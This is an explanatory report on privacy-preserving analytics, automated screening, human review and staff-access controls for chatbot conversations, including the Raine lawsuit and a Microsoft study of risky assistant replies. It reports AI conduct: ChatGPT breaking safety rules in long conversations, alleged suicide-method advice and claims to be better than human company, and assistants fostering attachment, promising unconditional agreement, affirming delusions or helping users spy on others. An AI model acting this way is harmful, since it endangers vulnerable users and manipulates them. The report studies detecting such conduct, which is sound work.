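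Newer systems lose less. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko et al., 2026) reports that Urania deteriorates quickly when ε is small, and introduces a replacement that doesn't use embeddings. Calliope gives a model a list of common keywords with noisy counts, asks it to propose topics, sorts the conversations into those topics, and repeats the process within each topic. If the noise wipes out the keywords, the model uses general knowledge to propose broad but coherent topics. Calliope costs about $175 to run on a million short texts, compared with $40 for Urania. It also suppresses rare keywords by design.

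In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could answer factual questions about WildChat using the output of either Urania or their own system, also called SHIP. At ε = 1, the model got 6% right with Urania and 63% with SHIP. The test favours SHIP because SHIP starts from the questions that analysts want answered, while Urania explores without any. Raising ε to 10 lifted Urania's score only to 7%, so most of its failure here came from the form of its output and not from the noise. SHIP also partly addresses the problem of rare categories by having a model suggest ones that the data may have been too sparse to reveal.

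Google has used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people made or edited images. The researchers found about 800 clusters, including "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing", without looking at any image or individual prompt. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, with δ = 0.

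That is over 100 times stricter than the setting at which Urania found only 8% of topics. Random sampling probably explains much of the difference, because a conversation that is unlikely to be in the sample is unlikely to affect the result. If an analysis includes each conversation with probability q, its effective ε falls to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). If q is 1 in 1,000, an ε of 3 becomes about 0.02. But overseers will also miss any problem that appears only in conversations outside the sample. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations.

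### Counting inside sealed hardware

Urania limits what an analysis publishes, but the provider still holds the conversations in readable form during the analysis. In October 2025 Google described a system that also removes this access (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). A model sorts users' text inside a TEE, where Google cannot read it, and the system releases only noisy counts.

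*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes how this works. The user's phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use. A key service, itself inside a TEE, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading anything, the phone checks a public log for both the policy and the key service's code, which outsiders can inspect.

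Inside the TEE, Gemma, a small open model from Google, answers a question about each transcript, such as what topic it covers. The system wipes the model's working memory after each upload so that nothing carries over. Another program counts the answers, adds noise, and releases the categories that pass a threshold. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives an example in which the analyst sees counts for reminders and business meetings but not for an alien encounter.

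Developers can change the question freely because the privacy guarantee comes from the counting, not the model. Lagzdin and Ramage write that even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that user. A question meant to find a user who needs help must therefore also fail to reveal that user.

To decide how much noise to add to the counts, the system estimates how many categories a typical upload falls into, using the 83rd percentile. Google adds noise to this estimate too, because Cheu and colleagues show that an exact one could reveal information about a single upload. Suppose an attacker wanted to know whether Alice's upload belonged to an embarrassing category as well as a normal one. The attacker could add 82 uploads that each fall into one category and 17 that each fall into two. Alice's upload would then rank 83rd, so an exact estimate would equal the number of categories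 hers falls into.

Google runs the system in Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises recordings. The system analyses a subset of transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Lagzdin and Ramage give the guarantee as ε = 1 per user, while Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit. Both can be right only if each user uploads only once in the period the guarantee covers.

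Recorder is a much easier case than a large chatbot. According to Tandon, the system handles batches of up to about 100,000 inputs on ordinary processors, and larger models will need specialised chips that can also run confidentially. The "provable" privacy guarantee also has limits. Researchers know of attacks on current TEEs, and the system Cheu and colleagues describe does not yet protect against side channels, such as how long a program takes to run.

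### The limit on noticing one person

The definition also limits how well anyone can detect a single emergency from the published results. Suppose a safety team sees only differentially private statistics and wants an alarm that sounds when a user is in danger. Let E be the set of results that trigger the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability of a result in E when the user's data is absent, and the detection rate is the same probability when it is present. The two datasets are neighbours, so

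detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detection rate is at most 2.718 × 0.1% + 0.0001%, or about 0.27%. The team would miss at least 997 emergencies out of 1,000. A better alarm or a better model for reading the statistics would not help, because the inequality holds for every set E.

The limit is looser if several users are in the same kind of danger. Applying the inequality once for each person gives a multiplier of e^(kε) for k people, a result called group privacy. For five people the multiplier is 148, so the limit rises to about 15%. The allowance δ also grows but stays below 0.01%. For seven people the formula gives 110%, so it no longer sets a limit.

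These figures are upper limits, and a real alarm can perform much worse. The table compares them with an almost ideal case, a noisy count at ε = 1 of a category that is normally empty. The alarm goes off when the published number is 7 or more, and it goes off falsely 0.07% of the time.

| Users in danger | Ceiling with 0.1% false alarms | Alarm on the noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.18% |
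| 3 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 15% | 10% |
| 7 | No useful limit | 73% |
| 10 | No useful limit | 99% |

So differential privacy need not hide 40 prisoners. If the provider already has a category for them, counts every conversation and sorts each one correctly, a noisy count at ε = 1 would show them clearly, whereas a Clio-style minimum of 50 would hide them. Differential privacy does hide one person or a handful under any arrangement with this ε.

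Sorting errors would probably cause more trouble than the noise. If a model wrongly puts one harmless conversation in a million into the category, a billion conversations a week would produce about 1,000 false matches. That number would vary by about 32 from week to week by chance. The 40 real cases would barely stand out, and a total of five would be undetectable even without added noise.

The team has more chances to detect a danger that lasts for months. If the same woman adds to the count every week and each weekly release has its own ε of 1, the ceiling disappears after seven weeks, just as it does with seven people in one week. But it also disappears for everyone else who writes every week, including the user with a secret illness. To keep its promise to that user, the provider has to spread one budget over the whole period, which keeps the woman hidden too.

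Differential privacy limits what a blackmailer can infer about a user from the results, but it limits a counsellor in the same way, so it also hides a user's emergency from people who could help. As with Clio, the provider can still learn about large groups of users and improve the assistant's answers to them.

### Running a separate search for emergencies

It may seem unfair to fault aggregate statistics for missing individuals. A nurse wouldn't use a hospital's annual infection rate to work out which patient has a fever. Chen and colleagues deliberately exclude questions about individual records, which they regard as a poor fit with privacy. On this view, a provider should publish private statistics and use a separate screening channel to look for people in danger.

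Urania can run alongside the monitoring of an ordinary chatbot. Google could still screen and review Gemini conversations as it already does, and a classifier could flag the woman's message on the same day that Urania counts it.

But the guarantee then covers much less than a user might expect. Suppose the screen catches 90% of emergencies and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It is then 900 times as likely to flag an emergency as a conversation without one, so if δ is negligible, ε must be at least 6.8 (the natural logarithm of 900). No screen this accurate can satisfy ε = 1. A provider that runs both channels can truthfully say that its published statistics have an ε of 1, but not that its staff learn only those statistics.

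The reply works less well for provably private insights, where the access policy sets in advance what may be done with the data. A policy can list more than one process, so a provider could include a screening program. But that program would have to release something about an individual, which the system is designed to prevent. The provider also could not add the program later for transcripts that users had already uploaded. This matters little for Recorder, because the system processes only some users' recordings and its purpose is to improve an app. A chatbot provider that handled every conversation this way would have no second channel unless it had planned one before collecting the data.

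A provider might also mistake the statistics for a safety check. Knop and Liu mention enforcing safety policies as one reason to study how people use chatbots, and differentially private statistics can reveal a common violation. But when a category is missing from the results, the analyst cannot tell whether it applied to nobody or to a few people, so a provider should not treat its absence as evidence that screening is unnecessary.

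Screening partly depends on aggregate analysis, which is one way to find out what to screen for. If a provider relies on private statistics for this, a new kind of harm may have to reach dozens of conversations before its name appears in the results. Cohen and colleagues say that telling a real new trend from noise as conversations keep arriving remains an open problem. Complaints and news reports can fill part of the gap, as can a model that suggests categories from general knowledge, as SHIP's does. Once someone has thought of a category, the screen can check each conversation for it and detect even a single case.

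## Screening chats automatically and choosing which ones a person reads

Automated screening can find a single person in danger. But when very few users are in danger, even an accurate program raises far more false alarms than real ones, and someone has to read them. The provider also needs a plan for what its staff will do when an alarm is real.

### From a message to a reviewer

Suppose a man types that he is going to wait outside his ex-wife's office and make her sorry. A classifier gives the message a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm it covers. OpenAI offers developers a free model that, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), returns these scores and also a yes or no. The yes or no depends on a threshold. If a provider sets the threshold for violence at 0.8 and the man's message scores 0.83, the system flags it, but it would not flag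 the same message at a threshold of 0.9.

Engineers judge a threshold by two measures. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the system flags. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases. A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision, because the system flags more harmless chats, such as those of crime novelists, along with more real threats. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's automatic blocks had missed some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

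A slower, more expensive model can then check what the classifier flagged. OpenAI uses both classifiers and reasoning models, though it does not say in what order they run. Its internal Safety Reasoner reasons through a written policy before classifying content, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Staff can therefore change the policy without retraining a classifier. But a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better on complex or subtle risks.

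The provider also has to decide how much text to score at once, because some risks become clear only over time, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges. To find scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, and it had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. This search would probably miss the woman whose partner took her bank card.

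At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged conversations or accounts by looking at the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for closer review. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health experts in difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the weapon or the date. Users and outsiders can also report content to OpenAI.

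A provider may have too few reviewers to keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep pace with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. A provider with a backlog can send reviewers the highest-scoring chats first. But a classifier's score usually measures how well the text fits a category, and is a poor guide to how soon anyone will be hurt. A vivid short story might reach a reviewer before a vague message from someone about to hurt himself or others.

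### Separate routes for violence and self-harm

OpenAI treats threats to others differently from self-harm. In August 2025 it said that a small team read the conversations of users who were planning to hurt someone else. The team could ban these users or, if it judged that serious physical harm was imminent, refer the case to the police. How certain a provider should be before making a referral became controversial after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

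At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. It relied on ChatGPT to respond with sympathy and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. OpenAI conceded that this could fail in a long conversation. ChatGPT might give the number when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its safety rules.

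OpenAI has since added human review to the self-harm route, so that it can alert someone close to the user. If a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, OpenAI may notify the parent after software and a trained reviewer find possible signs of acute distress. In May 2026 the company extended these alerts to adults (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, without giving any details of the chat.

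This arrangement protects privacy well, because the user chooses who is told and the contact learns very little. But it helps only people who sign up in advance. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Trusted Contact did not exist when she was struggling in late 2024. Even if it had, someone hiding her thoughts from everyone she knows might well not have nominated any of them.

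### Why most flags for violence are false

Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 1,200 of them are planning violence and reveal it in their conversations. That is one user in a million. The provider has an excellent classifier, which flags 99% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. (These figures are invented, and the accuracy is generous.)

The classifier catches 1,188 of the 1,200. But it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, about 1.2 million people, so only about one flag in a thousand is real. If each case takes ten minutes to review and reviewers work 40 hours a week, the provider needs about 5,000 reviewers to get through them all in a week. Suppose it adds a second automated stage that keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones.

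| | Planning violence | Everyone else | Share of cases that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion | 0.0001% | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,188 | About 1.2 million | 0.1% | About 5,000 |
| Kept by the second stage | 1,069 | About 12,000 | 8% | About 54 |

The work now needs about 54 people, but the system misses 131 of the 1,200. The classifier misses 12 of them, and the second stage discards the other 119.

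The provider could recover most of those 119 people by making the second stage less strict. If that stage kept 99% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, the system would miss only 24 people. The provider would need about 200 more reviewers, which a company of this size could afford, but they would also read the conversations of another 48,000 innocent people every week. The provider therefore can't rely on cost to set the threshold. It has to make the harder decision of how many strangers' private conversations staff should read to find one more dangerous person.

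The calculation assumes that the second stage can catch the classifier's mistakes. If both models were trained on similar examples, they may wrongly flag the same short story, and far more than 1% of false flags will survive. A second stage helps more when it is given information the classifier lacked, such as the rest of the conversation, where the user's request for a better ending to chapter nine shows that the text is fiction.

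The effect of an error rate also depends on whether it applies to users or to messages. In the example, 0.1% is the share of innocent users flagged in a week. If a classifier instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages, and its errors were random, someone who sent 100 messages a week would have nearly a 10% chance of a false flag that week. To keep that user's weekly chance at 0.1%, the classifier could make no more than about one error per 100,000 messages.

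Screening for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is easier than screening for threats in one respect, because investigators already know many of the images. OpenAI compares uploads with fingerprints of known images, including a library vetted by Thorn, a child protection organisation. A match is strong evidence even if such images are very rare. For images that may be new, the company uses Thorn's classifier, which has the same problem with rare cases as a classifier for threats. Threats can be worded in endless ways, so providers have no comparable library of them.

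According to Tech Policy Press, fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM exist, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests of them. A model card, a public document describing a model and its performance, can help. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists one for an OpenAI image classifier. When a card gives a precision figure, readers also need to know what share of the test images were illegal. The invented classifier in the table would have a precision of 99.9% if half the test images were illegal, but 0.1% if only one in a million were.

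### How many users may be in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania.

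These estimates have the same problem as the search for violent users. A classifier that wrongly marked one user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody was ill, most of the 0.07% that OpenAI found. The company acknowledged that small changes in its methods could change the results substantially, and that later measurements might not be comparable. The figures are best read as a rough picture of late 2025, but they still suggest that suicidal crises are far more common in these conversations than the one-in-a-million threat in the example.

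Among 1.2 billion users, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people a week. The same hypothetical classifier would produce almost 3 million flags a week, about 60% of them correct. At ten minutes per flag, reading them would take more than 12,000 reviewers. If a second stage removed all the false flags and nothing else, reading the rest would still take about 7,400.

When screening for violence, reviewers have to find a few real cases among many false ones. With suicide, the provider may have more real cases than its staff can read, and has to decide which people are in the greatest danger. This may be one reason OpenAI lets the model handle most conversations about suicide and sends alerts only in serious cases. Limiting alerts to linked or enrolled accounts also reduces the number of cases to review, but whether someone signed up may have little to do with whether they need help.

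### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with above 50% confidence and 23 with above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, even though the company already blocked requests for copyrighted lyrics.

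If these figures are right, even a threshold of 90% would have flagged Adam 23 times. The main problem seems to have been the lack of a rule about what should happen next, rather than a failure of detection. The human review that OpenAI described on the day the family sued was for users planning to harm others. For someone in Adam's position, the company described a sympathetic answer, a crisis line and automatic blocks on unsafe replies.

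According to the complaint, Adam's last photograph showed preparations for his suicide but scored 0% for self-harm. Someone who had read the earlier messages would have understood it immediately. A system that counted flags by account would already have recorded months of warnings, even without a flag on the photograph.

The family presents these figures as a real-time record from OpenAI's own systems, but attributes the photograph's score to the Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If lawyers produced some of the scores later by running saved messages through that tool, those scores would show what OpenAI could have detected rather than what its systems flagged at the time.

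In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, a defence that PC Gamer called unbelievable.

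OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later kept only part of them sealed. The full transcripts may well change how the conversations look, but ChatGPT's more than 100 referrals to help do not answer the complaint about oversight. If ChatGPT detected a need for help that often, OpenAI had even more reason to have a person look at the account.

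No trial has settled these questions. In January, a judge considered coordinating several suits, including the Raines' (Superior Court of California, 2026), and the court had combined them by late February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that in July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

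By 1 December 2026 the group had 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter standards of product liability law. The families respond that OpenAI made deliberate design choices, and that these are product defects.

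OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so a parent with a linked account might now receive an alert about a teenager like Adam. But the alerts may not be reliable. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of failed alerts. The same month, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

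### Scoring the assistant's replies

In November 2026 Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft proposed screening what the assistant writes, not the user's messages. They argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) that a provider cannot directly observe psychological harm, which depends on the user's circumstances and may take many conversations to develop. But it can observe and change its own model's behaviour.

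They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. In four, the assistant presents itself as human-like by claiming to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a personal history. In two others, it asks the user to stay because it would be lonely, or presents itself as better than human company. In the last two, it promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user spy on someone or expose their private information.

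To train their detectors, Akpinar and colleagues had models generate 47,062 replies, many in response to prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. Another model labelled the replies, and one person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. A second person might have disagreed with the labels more often. When OpenAI asked clinicians in 2025 whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

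The best detector had two stages, like the one in the invented example. A simple classifier that needed little computing power picked out suspicious replies, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of real cases in the tuning data. A large language model then judged only those replies, and the system flagged the ones it confirmed. Averaged over the eight behaviours, precision was 0.86 and recall was 0.76. When the large model judged every reply by itself, precision was 0.80 and recall was 0.78. The two-stage detector therefore produced fewer false flags but missed slightly more cases, and it cut the large model's work by 73%. On real conversations from WildChat, where the behaviours were rarer, it cut that work by 97.1%.

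The researchers also ran the detector on 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion. It flagged 14.9% of the assistant's replies, compared with 1.5% in WildChat. The flags also came in clusters. After a reply in which the assistant encouraged attachment, the next was about seven times as likely as an average reply to do the same. One "I feel sad about that" probably means little, but 30 such replies in an evening could be a useful warning.

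The WildChat result is puzzling because the two-stage detector should flag only replies that the large model also flags, and the large model alone flagged only 0.4%. Repeated runs of the large model can give different results, which may explain part of the gap, but the 1.5% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. The detector was also less accurate on posted conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, where its estimated precision was about 76%. Role-play was particularly hard to classify, because a line such as "takes your hand" may be fiction or a claim to have a body.

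This method could detect some of what the Raines describe. In their complaint, they quote ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had met only the version of Adam he was allowed to see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. That would probably count as presenting itself as better than human company. But the eight behaviours do not include giving advice about suicide methods, the most dangerous conduct the Raines allege. The method would also miss an assistant that repeatedly agreed that a man's neighbours were poisoning him, unless the assistant promised to agree whatever the evidence or claimed to have feelings about the matter.

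This method is even less likely to find harm that the assistant plays no part in. If the woman asks how to get her bank card back, a good assistant answers calmly and tells her where to find help. The man threatening his ex-wife may get a firm refusal. Neither reply shows any of the eight behaviours, so a detector that scores only replies would flag neither person. A provider can use such a detector to improve its model, but still needs another way to find users when the danger doesn't come from the assistant.

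The privacy benefit is also limited, because a reply often repeats what the user wrote. For example, "I'm sorry your partner took your card" reveals the main fact. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting the results, restricting access to them and deleting them when no longer needed. They also warn against using the flags to judge individual users. They suggest testing detectors on synthetic or outside data so that staff don't have to routinely read real conversations, though such tests cannot fully show what a detector misses among a provider's own users.

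### Users who are wrongly flagged

In the invented example, reviewers read the conversations of about 12,000 innocent people every week, or about 620,000 cases a year, with some people counted more than once. Most of these people would probably never find out. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company may notify users when it takes action against them. A reviewer who dismisses a case takes no such action, so the user has nothing to appeal despite having lost some privacy.

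People who regularly write about violence or distress, such as novelists, nurses and survivors of abuse, are likely to receive more false flags than other users. A system that counts flags by account might have drawn attention to Adam Raine, but it would also count many flags against a novelist who spends a year writing about a murder. Reviewers need to see enough of the conversation to tell such cases apart, so a rule that limits them to the flagged message could make wrongful decisions more likely.

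A wrongful ban does more damage, because OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately once it decides a user has committed a bannable offence, and it may also close the person's other accounts and block new ones. The user can appeal by email or through customer support. OpenAI may then reconsider the case with any new information, and it reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. It warns that misusing the complaints process, for example by sending plainly unfounded notices, may lead to further action. OpenAI does not promise to give details in every case, and a user who doesn't know which message caused the ban will struggle to explain it.

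An appeal cannot undo a notice already sent to a parent or friend. OpenAI accepts that a Trusted Contact message may not reflect exactly what the user is going through, so a person reviews each one before it goes out. Leaving out the transcript limits the damage, but the contact may still believe that the user is suicidal. Warning the user before the notice goes out helps only if they see the warning in time and can correct the mistake.

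Restoring an account can also put someone else at risk. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Staff who hear such an appeal can read the user's conversations and his explanation. Unless they also consider reports from the person he may be threatening, they could restore the account without knowing what he has done outside the chat.

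## Limiting and recording staff access

A flag gives a provider a reason to look at a conversation, but the provider still has to decide how much to show the reviewer, from a single message to everything the user has written in two years. Under tiered access, staff start with the least revealing material and need a stronger reason to see each further level.

### Five levels of access

The table sets out one possible scheme. The time limits are only illustrative.

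| What staff see | Who may see it | On what ground | For how long | What they can first recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Analysts and managers | Routine monitoring | Standing access | A common problem getting worse, such as a jump in self-harm flags after a new model comes out |
| Group summaries | A research team | An approved study | Until the study ends | A new kind of misuse, or many accounts acting together |
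| Redacted excerpts | Trained reviewers | A flag or an outside report | One shift | An emergency that the user states in one message |
| A full conversation without a name | Experienced reviewers | Serious doubt after reading the excerpt | One day | Harm that builds up over a conversation, such as a growing delusion |
| A named account with its history | A few investigators | Break-glass approval | A few hours, renewable | Harm spread over several conversations |

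Staff can first see serious harm to one person in the excerpts, because it doesn't show up in counts or group summaries. Even at the highest level of access, they could miss two pupils planning an attack from separate accounts. An investigator who opened one pupil's account would find questions about a bus and have no reason to open the other's.

Redaction can remove information that a reviewer needs. If software deletes every name, the reviewer can't tell whether a threat concerns a real person or a fictional character. Replacing each name with a short description, such as "former spouse" or "character in a play", would be better, though the software would sometimes choose the wrong description.

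The highest level gives an investigator both the woman's history and her name. The investigator needs only the history to connect her messages about the bank card, the broken wrist and the shelter, so the provider could show it under a code number and reveal her name only if someone has to contact her.

### An ambiguous message

A man writes to an AI assistant: "After Sunday nobody will have to worry about me. Can you help me write to my sister?" He may be planning to kill himself, or he may just be moving out of his sister's spare room.

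At the lowest level, his message adds one to a weekly count of self-harm flags that may already be in the millions. In the group summaries, his conversation is combined with thousands of others under a title such as "Help write letters to relatives", and nobody who sees the count or the summary learns that he exists.

Because a classifier flagged the message, a reviewer reads it along with the messages just before and after it. Those messages are about the wording of the letter and could fit either explanation. A more experienced reviewer then reads the whole conversation with the user's name removed. The user has asked who might take his dog, and when the assistant offered a crisis line, he replied that it wasn't like that. Giving away a pet can be a warning sign of suicide, so the case looks more serious than it did from the excerpt.

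The answer is in his history. Two weeks earlier, he asked the assistant to check a lease, starting on Sunday, for a flat that doesn't allow pets. The investigator closes the case.

But the history could just as easily have described a suicide attempt last spring, and the reviewer had to ask for it without knowing what it contained. The rule for when a reviewer may open a user's account therefore has to depend on how much doubt the conversation leaves and how bad the outcome could be. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't treat an innocent explanation as proof that the reviewer was wrong to look.

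### A break-glass review from start to finish

The term "break-glass access" comes from the glass that people break to reach a fire alarm. Such access is well established in hospitals, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*. Staff usually have to state a reason, and their access is logged and checked later. An AI provider could require more than this, since its staff rarely have to act within seconds.

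The trigger in the man's case is the reviewer's unresolved doubt. The reviewer writes down the reason, for example "Mentions Sunday and is rehoming his dog; recent chats may show whether he is moving house." With a written reason, unlike a menu option labelled "safety", the approver knows what to look for and an auditor has something to check.

A second person then approves or refuses the request. That person should not report to the reviewer, and an approver has to be on duty at night. If the danger seems immediate and nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes, the reviewer could open the account alone, and an auditor would check the decision the next day. OpenAI aims to finish its Trusted Contact reviews in under an hour, so a 15-minute wait would take up a quarter of that time.

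Approval should give staff access only to what the reason requires. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a design for health records, turns each emergency approval into a signed digital token that states what the clinician may see and when access ends. A separate part of the system enforces those limits. For the man with the dog, the token might cover four weeks of conversations and expire after three hours.

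The investigator may not need to read the conversations, because a model could search them instead. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) includes a test in which a user has found a confidential reference number in a request to an unfamiliar web address. The provider asks a model to investigate the saved conversation and give a short timeline of what caused the request. The model's tool can load one user's records at a time, but it loads all of that user's conversations unless the model specifies one, so a provider that wanted the narrowest access would have to impose the one-conversation limit itself. A model could search the man's history for a house move in the same way, though an investigator would probably want to see the passage about the lease before closing the case.

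The system should log which reviewer opened the account, which conversations they read, and who approved the access, and the reviewer must not be able to change the entry. Someone who took no part in the decision later compares the log with the reviewer's written reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes request tickets, approval emails and decision logs among the material outside auditors could request. An auditor could use these to check whether the reviewer gave the reason before opening the account or made it up afterwards.

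Finally, the provider tells the user about the access or records why it hasn't. Notice matters to people whose records others can open. In *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System*, one patient wanted to see who had viewed what and when. Another felt uncomfortable after discovering that a health worker had viewed their record without explanation, which suggests that a notice should include the reason for access.

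Notifying a user of a staff review can also put someone in danger. The notice could alert a man who is threatening his ex-wife. If a woman's partner reads her phone, he could learn from a message about a safety review that she has been asking for help. The provider could delay the notice in such cases, but someone should have to renew the delay every few months. Otherwise staff could withhold every notice indefinitely.

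### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic has published some of its rules for staff access, covering the conversations with its most capable models that it keeps for 30 days. By default, no staff can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records every access, and the reviewers can't suppress or change it.

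The first version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June 2026, set narrower grounds for access. Employees could open a conversation only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's written request. Anthropic also said that employees' tools prevented them from copying, exporting or downloading it. By July Anthropic had removed both promises from the page, though it may still follow them in practice.

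The July page referred readers to Anthropic's Trust Center, an online library of its security documents, for a technical white paper on the threats the company had considered and its privacy controls. By October the page no longer mentioned the white paper. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the white paper explains how Anthropic uses and protects the data and when it keeps data for longer than 30 days.

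Eligible customers can ask for a record of each time a person at Anthropic views their content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* promises an entry within two business days, giving the time, the message ID, the employee's team and a reason code. Views have two possible codes, one for a safety or usage-policy investigation and one for an incident affecting the customer. A customer can therefore learn that someone on the safety team read a message, but not what concerned them about it. Neither this document nor the retention page mentions a second approver.

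Anthropic also creates an entry when it preserves content beyond the usual period. In the June version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, Anthropic preserved content only after a person had viewed it. By November, an automated system could also preserve content, and Anthropic had added separate reason codes for policy investigations and child safety reports.

In a feature still in beta, Anthropic copies the entries into a signed log that customers can check on their own computers. They can confirm that an entry is in the log and that each new version of the log only adds to the last. The second check would fail if Anthropic later deleted or rewrote an entry, but someone has to run the check to notice. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes such logs as a way to detect wrongdoing promptly if people use them in a "tight feedback loop".

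Even a customer who checks the log every day could miss a view that nobody recorded. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft technical standard, points out that a log of this kind can show that a record is missing only if the record once existed. Anthropic's internal tools create an entry each time an employee views covered content. If an employee found a way around those tools, the log could pass every check and still be incomplete. The draft proposes comparing the log with a second record of the activity, kept by the source of the data.

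Customer-held keys can provide part of that second record. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes how an eligible organisation can encrypt some of its stored data with a key in its own cloud account, where the cloud company logs each use of the key. But Anthropic's systems hold keys in memory for short periods, so the log may not show each time someone views the data.

The customer can also disable the key, and Anthropic then loses access to the data within about an hour. This locks everything the key protects, including records the customer may want. It doesn't affect content that Anthropic has preserved for an investigation, because Anthropic re-encrypts that content so that it no longer depends on the customer's key.

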